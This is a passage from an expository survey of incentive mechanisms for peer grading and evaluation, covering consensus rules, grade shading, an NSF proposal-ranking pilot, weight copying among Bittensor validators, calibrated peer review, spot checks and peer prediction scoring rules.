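de Alfaro and Shavlovsky did in fact begin with ranking, in a tool they called CrowdRanker. A student wrote comments on each new submission and then had to drag it from the bottom of the list to its proper place. Many never dragged it. With careful ranking, a new submission should beat an earlier one about half the time, but on the first assignment it did so in only 36% of pairs. A strong reminder raised this to 41%. It reached about 50% only when students also had to enter a grade for each submission.

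Students said they felt uncomfortable ranking their classmates, and complained that a ranking could not show whether two submissions were almost equal or far apart. A later version asked for grades but didn't allow ties. The ban on ties became the most common complaint, because students liked to sort submissions into a few groups of equal quality. The designers then allowed ties and renamed the tool CrowdGrader, and many more classes accepted it. They do not conclude that students dislike ranking everywhere, since their interface or the way they introduced ranking may have caused the complaints.

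### Shading towards the average

The rule also distorts the grades given by students who do read the papers, because it rewards them for moving their grades towards what they expect their classmates to write. Suppose a paper strikes a student as a 9 in a class where deserved grades have a mean of 7 and a variance of 4, and the error in a single reading also has a variance of 4. Ignoring the ends of the scale, her best estimate of the paper's quality is 8, halfway between her own reading and the class average. If her classmates report what they see, she expects their grades to average 8, so she writes 8. She would likewise give a 6 to a paper that looked like a 5.

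But her classmates can reason the same way. If they all move halfway towards 7, she should expect an average of 7.5 for the paper that looked like a 9. If they expect that too, she should write 7.25. This reasoning stops only when every paper gets a 7. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) showed that paying people for matching reports elicits what is common knowledge among them rather than what each person believes. Here the students' common knowledge is the class average, since each student's impression of a paper is private.

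Shading also removes the incentive to read the papers. With honest classmates, reading all five lowers the student's expected loss by 1.28, which is worth 0.32 points, just enough to justify the time it takes. If her classmates shade halfway, the gain drops to 0.08 points, and a student who cares only about her result would give every paper a 7 without reading it. In real classes some students will grade honestly, which limits how far the others shade. If half the class does so, the others settle on about 7.7 for a paper that looks like a 9.

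Yoo and Zhan (2023), in *Economic Behavior of Information Acquisition*, model this choice for online courses. Their graders first decide how much effort to put into gathering information about a paper, then decide what score to report. When all graders are alike, the model has a single equilibrium, whereas under the bare rule any constant grade can be one. Grades in this equilibrium are biased towards the mean, so good work is graded too low and poor work too high. Yoo and Zhan argue that this discourages students from learning. In the example above, if everyone shades grades halfway towards the mean, a student who improves her paper from a 7 to a 9 gains only one point. They propose a "scale-shift" grading scheme to adjust the bias and make grading more accurate. Stretching compressed grades back out can help only while the grades still differ, so it would not help in a class that gives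 only 7s.

Teachers will find it harder to spot students who shade their grades toward the class average than students who give every paper a 10, because cautious grading produces much the same grades as a set of average papers would. Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) therefore extended a statistical model of grading to allow for students who report something close to the class average without doing the work of grading.

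### The NSF's two places

Merrifield and Saari's plan for allocating telescope time applied the consensus rule to rankings, and in 2013 the NSF adapted it for a pilot in its sensors and sensing systems programme. Naghizadeh and Liu describe and analyse the procedure in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013). Programme directors sorted proposals into groups of 25 to 40. Each applicant had 30 days to review seven proposals from her own group and rank them as she thought the group would. An applicant who failed to do so had her own proposal disqualified.

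The first place in a reviewer's list earned a proposal 6 points, the next 5, and so on down to 0. These points, added up over its seven reviewers, gave the proposal its position in the group's overall ranking. To score a reviewer, the NSF compared her seven places with the order of the same seven proposals in the overall ranking, and added up the differences. If this sum is $Q$, her own proposal rose by

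$$2 \times \frac{24 - Q}{24}$$

places on average, where 24 is the sum for a completely reversed list. Swapping two neighbouring proposals in an otherwise perfect list gives $Q = 2$ and costs a sixth of a place.

Naghizadeh and Liu wrote before the pilot ran, so their results come from theory and simulation. They simulated 25 applicants, of whom about 15% would get funding, over 100,000 random assignments of reviewers. Their main test case was an applicant just below the funding line who reverses her ranking to hurt her strongest rivals. This could improve her chance of funding by as much as 30% without the bonus, but lowered it by about 8% with the bonus. That is a considerable effect for a reward of two places, and it led them to favour the bonus on balance. But they tested only this rather crude form of sabotage and did not show that honest ranking is an equilibrium. They also assumed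 that all reviewers make their best effort, so their simulations can't show whether the bonus makes anyone read more carefully. In a small field where applicants know each other's names, reviewers might agree fairly well if they rank proposals by reputation.

The bonus also hurt some careful reviewers. A middling proposal that lands in several weak batches collects many first places and rises in the overall ranking. A reviewer who sees it in a strong batch and correctly ranks it in the middle disagrees with the consensus. In the simulation, even perfect reviewing changed applicants' chances by up to about 4%, to the disadvantage of the better proposals. The NSF had argued that if everyone reviewed excellently, everyone would move up equally and the order would not change.

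The bonus did little to stop two applicants from helping each other. In one case, an applicant whose proposal was 18th from the worst put her ally's, which was 20th, at the top of her list and reversed the rest. She lost about 0.3% of her own chance of funding and raised her ally's by almost 30%. An applicant can do this only if she is assigned to review her ally, which happens in roughly three cases out of ten, but two applicants can agree to help each other before they know the assignments.

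Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a proposal that half of its reviewers saw as five places better than it was and the other half as five places worse. This disagreement hurt strong proposals and helped weak ones, because a top proposal has little to gain from extra praise and a lot to lose from harsh reviews, while the reverse is true of a mediocre one. The reviewers also lost part of their bonus for disagreeing, even though their reviews were honest. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to hide their enthusiasm, as students do when they shade their grades.

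de Alfaro and Shavlovsky accepted this criticism for research grants but thought it mattered less for homework. In their experience, students rewarded originality more readily than teaching assistants did, since assistants tended to take off a fixed number of points per error to avoid arguments. They also thought that a couple of places in a ranking would be too small a reward for students, who are always weighing an hour of reviewing against an hour on another course.

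### Bittensor and the copied scores

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI services in its own token, uses a consensus rule to distribute real money. It is divided into markets called subnets, each for one service, such as answering prompts or storing files. Miners do the work and validators score it. Miners receive 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and validators and their backers receive another 41%. A participant can't be both a miner and a validator in the same subnet, so validators don't grade direct rivals there, but they can still guess a score instead of reading the work.

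A validator's score counts in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. In Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the benchmark for a miner is the highest score that at least half of the stake supports, meaning that validators with that much stake gave the miner at least that score. Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Only 40% of the stake supports 0.6, but 75% supports 0.3, so the benchmark is 0.3. The protocol then cuts the first validator's score to 0.3. The benchmark is in effect a median weighted by stake, and a minority of the stake cannot raise a miner's score above it.

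For each miner, a validator earns a share that grows with its stake and with the score it gave, up to the benchmark. Any part of the score above the benchmark earns nothing. Opentensor, the network's developer, showed in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) that, under simplifying assumptions, a validator therefore earns the most by reporting the consensus.

Students have to guess the consensus, but Bittensor's validators could look it up because every score was public. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators did no evaluation, waited for the others' scores, and submitted the median. They earned more per token staked than any honest validator, because honest validators sometimes disagree with the median. But copiers depend on other validators to do the evaluating. As more validators copy, fewer are left to notice when a miner gets better or worse, and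 bad miners keep their income for longer.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Validators' income correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake, but only at about 0.50 with their agreement with the consensus. The correlation with stake is unsurprising, since the formula multiplies a validator's pay by its stake. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of participants held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of participants could form a majority, so the "consensus" there can be the opinion of a few large holders.

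Lui and Sun treat agreement with the consensus as a measure of validators' performance and suggest paying more for it, partly to discourage copying. This would probably encourage copying instead, because a validator that copies the exact median gets the best possible agreement score and so would gain the most from a larger reward.

Bittensor's remedy is to have validators submit encrypted scores, which the network reveals only after a set delay, so a copier has only old scores to work from. Opentensor simulated this on historical data from 30 subnets, with an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's earnings per token below those of the median validator. The delay needed ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. On the other ten subnets, no tested delay was enough.

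If the copier stopped validating and lent its stake to an honest validator, it would pay an 18% commission. Copying therefore remained worthwhile as long as it earned more than 82% of what the median validator earned, and it did so on all 30 subnets. A longer delay also hurts new miners, who wait longer for recognition and may lose their place in the subnet before they get it.

In its documentation from August 2026, Bittensor says that the delay makes copying "impossible", but only if miners' performance changes while the scores are hidden. If the ranking of miners stays much the same from day to day, yesterday's scores are still accurate enough to copy, and Bittensor concedes that nothing can then prevent copying.

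## Checking graders against known answers

Under a consensus rule, graders who all make the same mistake look accurate. A teacher can catch shared mistakes by grading some of the papers herself, either beforehand, to test students on papers whose grades she already knows, or afterward, to check a sample of what they graded.

### Tests before grading

Calibrated Peer Review, a web tool from the University of California, Los Angeles, tests students' grading before they grade classmates. *Writing to Learn* (Prichard, 2005) describes how it worked in two neuroscience courses. Each student wrote an essay, then graded three sample essays that the instructor had written: one good, one middling and one poor. For each sample, she answered ten questions about content and style and gave an overall grade from 1 to 10. If her answers were too far from the instructor's, she got one more try. She then graded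 three classmates' essays and finally her own. If she failed the calibration, the software left her grades out of her classmates' essay scores.

Prichard gave judging far more weight than writing. The essay counted for 15% of the result, accuracy on classmates' essays for 60%, the calibration for 15% and accuracy on the student's own essay for 10%. Balfour reports in *Assessing Writing in MOOCs* that more than 500 institutions were using the tool by 2004, and that the course provider Coursera later preferred some form of "calibrated peer review" to machine scoring.

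The peer grades for an essay came within half a point of Prichard's assessment 75% of the time. Students' grades were compared with the instructor's grade on the sample essays and with the average of three peer grades on classmates' essays. In the two courses, they were 1.04 and 1.37 points away on the samples and 0.88 and 0.93 points away on classmates' essays. Prichard takes the smaller distance as a sign that the calibration had trained the students. But a student's own grade was one of the three in the average, so the distance would probably have shrunk even if she had learned nothing.

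Students who pass a calibration can still disagree with the instructor later. At Rice University, students could grade classmates' posters only after their ratings of three sample posters fell within a set tolerance. Saterbak, Moturu and Volz (2017), in *Using a Teaching Intervention and Calibrated Peer Review™ Diagnostics*, compared the students' later ratings with the instructor's on whether a poster presented its key results clearly, using a three-point scale. Students gave the same rating as the instructor in 41% of cases and a more generous one in 52%. In later years, after the instructor added a class on graphs and tables, agreement rose to 55%.

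Calibration measures whether a student can grade like the instructor when she knows she is being tested, but not whether she will grade the next paper as carefully. Students can also game the deviation allowed from the reference grade. When Prichard allowed two points, some students gave an 8 to essays that deserved a 9 or 10. An 8 passes if the reference grade is anywhere from 6 to 10, while a 10 passes only if it is 8 or higher.

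### Hidden test papers

A teacher can make the check harder to game by mixing papers that have already been graded in with the rest. *Game Theory Based Peer Grading Mechanisms For MOOCs* (Wu, Tzamos and colleagues, 2015) proposes a scheme in which each student grades two papers without knowing which one the professor has already graded. Wu and colleagues tried the idea on anonymous online participants, who counted orange objects in two sets and earned a reward for accuracy on one of them. People who did well on the rewarded set also did well on the other. Wu and colleagues see this as confirmation that the scheme works, but the same correlation would appear if some people were better at counting than others.

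The participants also couldn't compare notes, as students can. Once students know which paper is the test, they can grade it carefully and skip the other. They may identify it easily, because a test paper that goes to the whole class turns up in far more piles than a real one. In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016) imagine students asking one another who else got "the Android app where the ball goes through the green wall". Test papers are harder to identify when there are more of them, but they take more of everyone's time, and each new assignment needs a new set.

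Spot checks avoid this problem because the test papers are ordinary submissions. Students cannot identify them as long as the instructor keeps her choice secret until the grading is over.

### How many papers to check

de Alfaro and colleagues worked out how often an instructor has to check. In their scheme, if she has graded any of a student's papers, the student's grader score depends on the distance from the instructor's grade. Otherwise it depends on the distance from the average of the other graders.

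Take a paper that deserves $q$, and suppose everyone else gives it $D$ without reading it. The instructor checks it with probability $p$. A student who gives it $g$ expects a penalty of

$$\alpha\left[(1-p)(g-D)^2 + p\,(g-q)^2\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much a squared error costs her. If she copies the others and writes $D$, this comes to $\alpha p (D-q)^2$. If she reads the paper, at a cost of $C$, she learns $q$, and her best report is $(1-p)D + pq$. The penalty is then $\alpha p(1-p)(D-q)^2$. Reading therefore saves her $\alpha p^2 (D-q)^2$, which exceeds the cost when

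$$p > \sqrt{\frac{C}{\alpha\,(D-q)^2}}.$$

If the instructor wants to rule out equilibria with errors larger than $\sigma$, she needs

$$p > \sqrt{\frac{C}{\alpha\,\sigma^2}}.$$

If a paper deserves a 6, everyone else writes 10 and $p$ is 0.5, the first student to read the paper does best to report 8 rather than the 6 she finds. Once the others have come down to 8, the best report is 7, then 6.5. Each round multiplies the distance from the deserved grade by $1-p$, so more checking also gets a class out of a bad habit sooner.

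In de Alfaro and colleagues' typical class, a five-minute review costs $C = 1/16$ of a point, and $\alpha = 1/4$ is the share of the result that grading carries. For $\sigma = 1$ the bound is then 0.5. In a class of 100 where each student reviews five papers, an instructor who grades 13 random papers has a 51% chance of sharing at least one with any given student. (Each individual paper has only a 13% chance of a check. The example uses the student's chance because one checked paper is enough to determine her score.)

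This example is too optimistic because it compares the time for one review with the penalty for all five. The penalty is an average over a student's papers, so she has to read all five for the full benefit. That takes 25 minutes and raises $C$ to 5/16. The bound for $\sigma = 1$ is then 1.12, which no probability can reach. Even if she knew that the instructor would check her, she would lose only 0.25 points for being one point off, less than the 0.31 points she would give up by reading. An instructor who accepts errors of two points needs a probability of 0.56, or 15 papers. So 13 papers is about right, but it gives a weaker guarantee than the example suggests.

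The theorem assumes that the instructor's grades are accurate and that students react only to a paper's quality, and so don't coordinate on something like its title or layout. A student also can't tell whether a paper is far from $D$ before she opens it, so she has to decide on the basis of the whole pile. The bound therefore limits the average squared error, and a few papers may still get badly wrong grades.

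This also means that spot checks may replace one lazy habit with another. Suppose everyone gives 10s, the papers deserve a 7 on average and $p$ is 0.5. A student can then improve her expected score by writing 8.5 on everything without reading any of the papers. If her classmates do the same, grades keep falling until everyone writes 7. At that point, reading the papers is worth the effort only if the variance of the deserved grades is greater than $C/(\alpha p^2)$.

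### What happened in CrowdGrader

De Alfaro and colleagues added instructor checks to CrowdGrader after some classes had drifted towards giving everyone the top grade. In 31 later assignments that used the checks, with 3,781 submissions, 11.3% of graders gave only top grades, down from 24.3%. The instructors' own grades were within 5% of the top for 62.7% of the papers that students had given top grades, and within 10% for 73.3%. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion in giving unjustified top grades "effectively ceased".

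The drop is large and fits the theory, but the comparison was not randomised. Instructors chose whether to use the checks, and those who did may have run stricter courses or set harder homework. The earlier figure also includes the class in which up to 60% of students gave only top grades, and that class may have supplied more than a quarter of the assignments.

The confirmation rates are harder to interpret because nobody measured them before the change. About a quarter of the top grades were still more than 10% too high, which might reflect ordinary generosity or some remaining laziness. Students who switched from giving everyone a 10 to giving everyone an 8.5 wouldn't appear in either figure.

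### A tree of graders

With flat checking, the instructor's work grows with the size of the class. To give each student in a class of 1,000 the same 50% chance of being checked, she would have to grade about 130 papers. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore recommend flat checking only for classes of up to a few hundred students.

In larger classes, the students form a tree with the instructor at the top. The instructor grades one paper from each of five students' piles, each of those students does the same for five more, and so on down the tree. Every student reviews five papers without knowing which one the person above is also grading. A student's penalty is the squared difference between the two grades for that paper. With five levels of students, the instructor grades five papers for a class of 3,905.

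The proof works from the top down. The instructor checks the first five students, so grading honestly is their best strategy. Those honest graders check the next 25 students, who therefore also do best by grading honestly, and the same holds at every level below. Honest grading is therefore the only equilibrium if the penalty is high enough. Since a student who skips one paper has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than five times the effort she saves.

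De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues extended the proof to graders who make mistakes, for tasks with a right and a wrong answer. If the acceptable error rate is 10%, the penalty must be 1.25 times as large as it would be with a perfect supervisor, and at 40% it must be five times as large. The same penalty works at every level of the tree, however deep it is.

Students need to know their own level, but not who is above them. If they don't know their level, each student will reason that the person checking her is probably another classmate. With five papers each and more than ten students, giving the same answer to everything is then an equilibrium, and it takes less effort than honest grading.

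A student has only an uncertain impression of the grade a paper deserves, so she shades numerical grades towards the class average, as under the consensus rule. The shading increases with depth, because each level has to predict the shaded grades of the level above. In the earlier example, a paper that looks like a 9 gets an 8 at the first level, 7.5 at the second and 7.25 at the third. The simple proof doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that a student can report the deserved grade if she wants to.

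The reward for reading shrinks even faster. When grading counts for 25% of the result, reading all five papers is worth 0.5 points at the first level but only 0.125 at the second, while the effort of reading them is equivalent to losing 0.31 points. A second-level student who cares only about her result would give every paper a 7. A higher penalty would help, but the benefit of reading falls by a factor of four with each level, and most of the class is at the bottom.

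The tree can also be unfair, because a student's grader score depends on one classmate's opinion of one paper. If that classmate was careless, the student can lose marks for grading accurately. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that the scheme treats students differently from the start, since the instructor checks only a few of them.

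### Using the expected spread of grades

An instructor who has taught a course before often knows roughly how grades should be distributed. De Alfaro and colleagues use this knowledge in a scheme that needs no checking. A student's loss is

$$A_u - \gamma V,$$

where $A_u$ is her average squared distance from the other graders' average, and $V$ is the variance of the grades given. The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If everyone gives 10s, $A_u$ is 0 but so is $V$. If everyone grades accurately, $A_u$ is still 0 and $V$ is the natural spread of the papers, so everyone does better. Adding random noise to a constant grade doesn't help, because it raises $A_u$ by more than it raises $\gamma V$. The instructor needs the expected spread to choose a $\gamma$ that makes reading worth the effort.

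The scheme rewards students more when they all grade honestly than when they are all lazy, but shared laziness is still an equilibrium. If everyone else gives only 10s, a student who varies her grades loses more for disagreeing than she gains for the variance.

Both definitions of $V$ can be unfair to a student. If $V$ is the variance of the grades she gives, she is at a disadvantage when she happens to get five papers of similar quality. If $V$ is the variance of all the grades in the class, an honest student loses marks when her classmates are lazy.

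The version based on a student's own grades also rewards exaggeration. The published proof doesn't cover this because it includes only accurate grades, constant grades and random noise. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and honest classmates, a student does best by moving every grade 25% further from the average. If the average is 7, a 9 becomes 9.5 and a 5 becomes 4.5. If her classmates do the same, she has a reason to exaggerate even more.

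### Checking some reports more than others

In a course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia, about 70 students wrote weekly essays, too many for the teaching assistants (TAs) to grade alone. Wright and Thornton's *Mechanical TA* describes a system that combined calibration with spot checks. TAs graded every essay that new reviewers had reviewed, until those reviewers showed they could apply the grading guidelines and were promoted. Promoted students got full marks for their reviews unless a TA checked them. TAs checked some essays at random and every essay with a mark of 80% or more, because a lazy student would probably give high grades. In the checks, promoted students' reviews were clearly better than those of students still under supervision.

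*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2020) studies how best to vary the checks in a simplified model with two grades, here called pass and fail. Reading a paper takes a student effort $c$ and gives her an impression that may be wrong. She earns a reward $R$ if a TA checks her report and agrees with it, and nothing otherwise.

In one of their examples, 80% of papers deserve a pass, students and TAs are each right 90% of the time, and $R$ is 25 times $c$. A student who writes "pass" without reading agrees with the TA 74% of the time, and one who reads agrees 82% of the time. Because reading raises agreement by only 8 percentage points, a TA who is equally likely to check any report must check half of them to make reading worthwhile for students.

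The TA can do less work by checking passes and fails at different rates:

$$x_{\text{pass}} = \frac{c/R}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{fail})-P(\text{fail})}, \qquad x_{\text{fail}} = \frac{c/R}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{pass})-P(\text{pass})}.$$

Here $P(\text{fail})$ is the probability that a grader sees a fail, and $P(\text{fail}\mid\text{fail})$ is the same probability given that another grader has seen one. In the example, the TA checks about 10% of passes and 29% of fails. A grader who reports "pass" without reading the paper is usually right but seldom checked, while one who reports "fail" without reading is checked more often but usually wrong. Both guesses have the same expected reward, and reading the paper earns just enough more to make up for the effort, whatever the other students do. With three graders per paper, the chance that a TA has to read a given paper falls from 0.5 to 0.18. With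 ten graders it falls to 0.23, because at least one of them is more likely to report a fail.

In this model, TAs check the rarer grade more often, whereas Mechanical TA concentrates checks on high grades. They differ because they reward graders differently. A student in Mechanical TA keeps full marks unless a check lowers them, while a student in the model earns nothing unless her grading is checked.

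The best scheme sometimes leaves a TA's grade unused. If a TA grades a paper because one student failed it, the scheme must not automatically use that grade to reward another student who passed it, because students who pass papers without reading them would then be rewarded too much. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using every available TA grade would increase the total amount of checking.

The savings make grader scores depend more on luck. In this example, an honest student who reads five papers has a 54% chance of earning nothing for her grading, compared with 7% under equal checking. The result also covers only two grades and requires the instructor to know the probabilities in advance.

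### Should peers fill the gaps?

An instructor who checks only some papers still has to decide how to score students' grading of the rest. De Alfaro and colleagues compare students' grades with those their classmates gave, partly because they think this strengthens the incentive for students whom the instructor doesn't check. It does if the classmates grade carefully, because a lazy grader then loses marks even without a check.

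In a lazy class, the comparison with classmates has the opposite effect, because it rewards students for copying the others. Suppose that unchecked students receive a fixed score instead. The penalty for copying is then $\alpha p(D-q)^2$, and reading removes all of it, whereas with the comparison reading reduced the penalty by only $\alpha p^2(D-q)^2$. In the original example, the required probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the instructor can grade 6 papers instead of 13.

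Gao and colleagues showed that this holds beyond CrowdGrader's formula, for peer prediction rules, which reward a report for its statistical relation to other reports. These rules are unreliable when students can base their grades on something they can all see at a glance, such as an essay's length or layout, because their grades can then agree perfectly without anyone reading the essay. No rule that relies only on the reports, without prior knowledge of their statistics, can reliably distinguish judgments of quality from judgments of layout.

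Gao and colleagues then compared two ways of using spot checks. In the plain version, unchecked students receive a fixed reward, and enough checking makes honest grading the best strategy whatever the others do. In the combined version, a peer-prediction rule scores the unchecked reports. For this version they set a weaker goal, that honest grading should leave everyone at least as well off as any other equilibrium, but it still needed at least as much checking as the plain version. The theorem assumes that when reading takes no effort and nobody checks, agreeing on the low-effort signal gives everyone a higher reward than honest grading. Under natural conditions, this was true of every rule of this kind that they knew of.

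Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that this condition guarantees the result, because it assumes peer prediction fails on its own. They also note that Gao and colleagues keep the rewards fixed, although an employer could check less often and pay more for each success. That works for crowd workers but less well for students, whose grading can count for only a limited part of a course mark. Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort signals are a serious problem in practice. People who label language models' answers, for instance, can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true.

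To compare rules on one scale, Xu and colleagues ask what share of the tasks an ideal spot checker, who knows the right answers, would have to check to motivate graders as well as a given rule does. They call this share the rule's spot check equivalence. A value of 1 means the rule is as good as checking every task, and 0 means it is no better than paying people at random. In principle, one can calculate it from the total payment needed to sustain a given level of effort. They prove that, under certain statistical assumptions, one can also calculate it from measurement integrity, which takes much less computation.

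In a simulation, 50 workers each labelled 50 items, with five workers per item. At a moderately high level of effort, simple output agreement did better than checking 60% of the items, and several more elaborate rules came close to the performance of checking 50%. When everyone made little effort, all the peer-prediction rules did poorly because each worker's reference grade was mostly noise.

The simulation behind these figures leaves out the problem that concerned Gao and colleagues. The simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort guessed independently and at random. They had no shared signal that took little effort to observe, and they couldn't agree to give everything the same label.

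## Paying for reports that predict other reports

Spot checks require someone with the skill and time to grade the papers properly. Peer prediction rules need no such person because they use only the graders' reports. Output agreement, which rewards a grader for matching one classmate's report, is the crudest of these rules, and later ones are mostly attempts to fix its faults.

### Forecasting one report from another

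One fault of paying graders to match other reports is that an honest grader may expect to be in the minority. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%. Ann buys it and is dissatisfied. She now thinks it is probably poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the website pays her for matching the next rating, she can expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied.

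Miller and colleagues instead let the website turn Ann's report into a forecast of the next one. If she reports that she was satisfied, the website forecasts a 71% chance that the next buyer will be too. If she reports that she wasn't, it forecasts 54%. It then pays her for the accuracy of the forecast, using a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects the highest score only if the forecast contains the probabilities she really believes. The simplest one is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

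$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{next report} \mid \text{her report}).$$

If Ann honestly reports her dissatisfaction, her expected score is $0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69$. If she claims to be satisfied, it is $0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75$. She doesn't have to calculate this herself if she trusts the website to do it correctly. The website can add a constant to the scores so that nobody has to pay.

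The website has to know how common each type of product is and how often each type satisfies a buyer, and the raters have to share these beliefs. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. A rater who knows something the website doesn't may still give a false report to correct the website's forecast. Miller and colleagues would therefore let raters state their own beliefs, preferably before they see the product.

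One grader's impression must also carry some information about another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on language-model tools for economic theory, describes a proposed scheme for honest grading that did not meet this condition. The scheme scored each grader on a statistic designed to be independent of what she had seen, so it could not reward honesty. An internal reviewer rejected it.

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but in their own example buyers score higher in another equilibrium, where they all claim to be satisfied whatever their experience. Each then scores $\ln 0.71 = -0.34$, while honest buyers average $-0.63$. A buyer who reports dissatisfaction while the others claim to be satisfied scores $-0.62$, so no buyer gains by deviating alone.

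The reward for finding anything out is also small. Someone who claims to be satisfied without trying the product, while everyone else is honest, averages $-0.656$, only 0.024 less than an honest buyer. Miller and colleagues point out that the website can multiply all payments until effort is worthwhile. The multiplier here would have to be about 41 for each unit of effort, and the best and worst payments would then differ by 37 units. In the typical class of de Alfaro and colleagues, the effort of a five-minute review is worth 1/16 of a point, so the difference would be 2.3 points per paper, when all of a student's grading together counts for only 2.5.

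### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, wanted a rule that rewards effort and needs very little prior knowledge. They credit David Evans of the course provider Udacity with raising the problem that students who grade carefully on a screening test may not do so on real homework.

Their rule uses the fact that each student grades several papers. Suppose Ann and Ben have both graded paper 1, Ann has also graded paper 2, and Ben has also graded paper 3. In the simplest version, Ann gains a point if their grades for paper 1 match, and loses a point if her grade for paper 2 matches his for paper 3. Papers 2 and 3 have nothing to do with each other, so a match between them measures how often the two would agree by chance. Her expected score is

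$$P(\text{match on the same paper}) - P(\text{match on different papers}).$$

Suppose 80% of papers are good, the rest are bad, and each grader is right 90% of the time. Two honest graders agree on a paper when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Each reports "good" for $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of papers, so their reports on different papers match with probability $0.74^2 + 0.26^2 = 0.615$. The expected score is the difference between these two probabilities, about 0.205.

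Two graders who always say "good" score 0, because they match every time on different papers as well as on the same one. The table compares this with other grading habits.

| What the grader does | Plain agreement, if both do it | Minus chance, if both do it | Minus chance, if the other grader is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 0.82 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Always says "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
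| Reads and reports the opposite | 0.82 | 0.205 | −0.205 |
| Says "good" if the paper is long | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives graders a higher score. Two graders who both invert their reports score just as high, as the third row shows. They consider this strategy unnatural and risky, since a grader who inverts alone loses points. That seems right for students, who would have little reason to start inverting.

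The last row shows a more serious problem, and quantifies the warning by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown about features that students can see at a glance. It assumes that half of the papers are long, that length is unrelated to quality, and that everyone can see length without error. Grading by length then scores more than twice as much as honest grading. Even perfect graders would score only 0.32, because the rule rewards agreement most when the two grades are equally common. In this example, grading by any irrelevant feature that graders see without error scores higher than honest grading if between 12% and 88% of the papers have it.

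This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that a grader who makes no effort can only guess at random.

A student gains nothing by being the first to grade by length. But if a share $x$ of the class does so and the rest grade honestly, grading by length earns her $0.5x$ and grading honestly earns her $0.205(1-x)$. Grading by length earns more once 29% of the class does it, or a smaller share if reading takes effort.

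Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted graders, such as teaching assistants, eliminate the equilibria in which everyone guesses. The rule works without identifying them. If any of Ann's possible partners is reliable, she earns something by reading honestly and nothing by guessing. But if trusted graders make up 5% of her possible partners and the others guess, reading earns her only about 0.01 per paper, so payments must be 20 times larger than in an honest class to make the same effort worthwhile. Trusted graders are also a weak defence against the length habit, since they would have to make up 71% of her partners before honest reading earned her more than following the habit.

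The general formula for two graders who are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$2\,P(\text{good})\,P(\text{bad})\,(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If Ben is right only 70% of the time, Ann's expected score halves, although her grading hasn't changed. If 95% of the papers are good, two careful graders each have an expected score of only 0.06. Easy homework therefore weakens the incentive to read, as it does under the consensus rule.

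Luck also affects a grader's score. In the simplest version of the rule, an honest grader gains a point on 32% of papers, loses one on 11% and gets nothing on the rest.

### More than two grades

On a finer scale, two careful graders often give neighbouring grades, but a rule that rewards only exact matches counts a 7 and an 8 as a disagreement. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder et al., 2016) proposed correlated agreement, which counts two grades as a match if graders give that pair to the same paper more often than to two different papers. The score is again matches on the same paper minus matches on different papers.

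Suppose honest graders produce the following pairs. The number in brackets is the probability of the same pair on two different papers.

| First grader | Second: low | Second: middle | Second: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.105) | 0.02 (0.105) |
| Middle | 0.08 (0.105) | 0.14 (0.1225) | 0.13 (0.1225) |
| High | 0.02 (0.105) | 0.13 (0.1225) | 0.20 (0.1225) |

Middle and high occur together slightly more often than by chance, so the rule counts them as a match. Adding up the differences for all matching pairs gives honest graders an expected score of 0.22.

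Under the guarantee that Shnayder and colleagues call "informed truthfulness", no equilibrium scores higher than honest reporting, and grading without looking at the papers scores strictly lower. Other informative strategies may tie with honesty. In the example, a grader who reports every middling paper as high still scores 0.22, because middle and high match exactly the same grades. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) rules this out on the condition that no two grades have the same list of matches. A teacher who needs to separate middling papers from excellent ones should check this condition first.

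The teacher only needs to know which pairs of grades tend to occur together, not the exact probabilities. Another version learns this from the reports if there are enough papers, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. If all the graders judge by length, however, it will also learn the pattern this creates in their grades.

### Honesty whatever the others do

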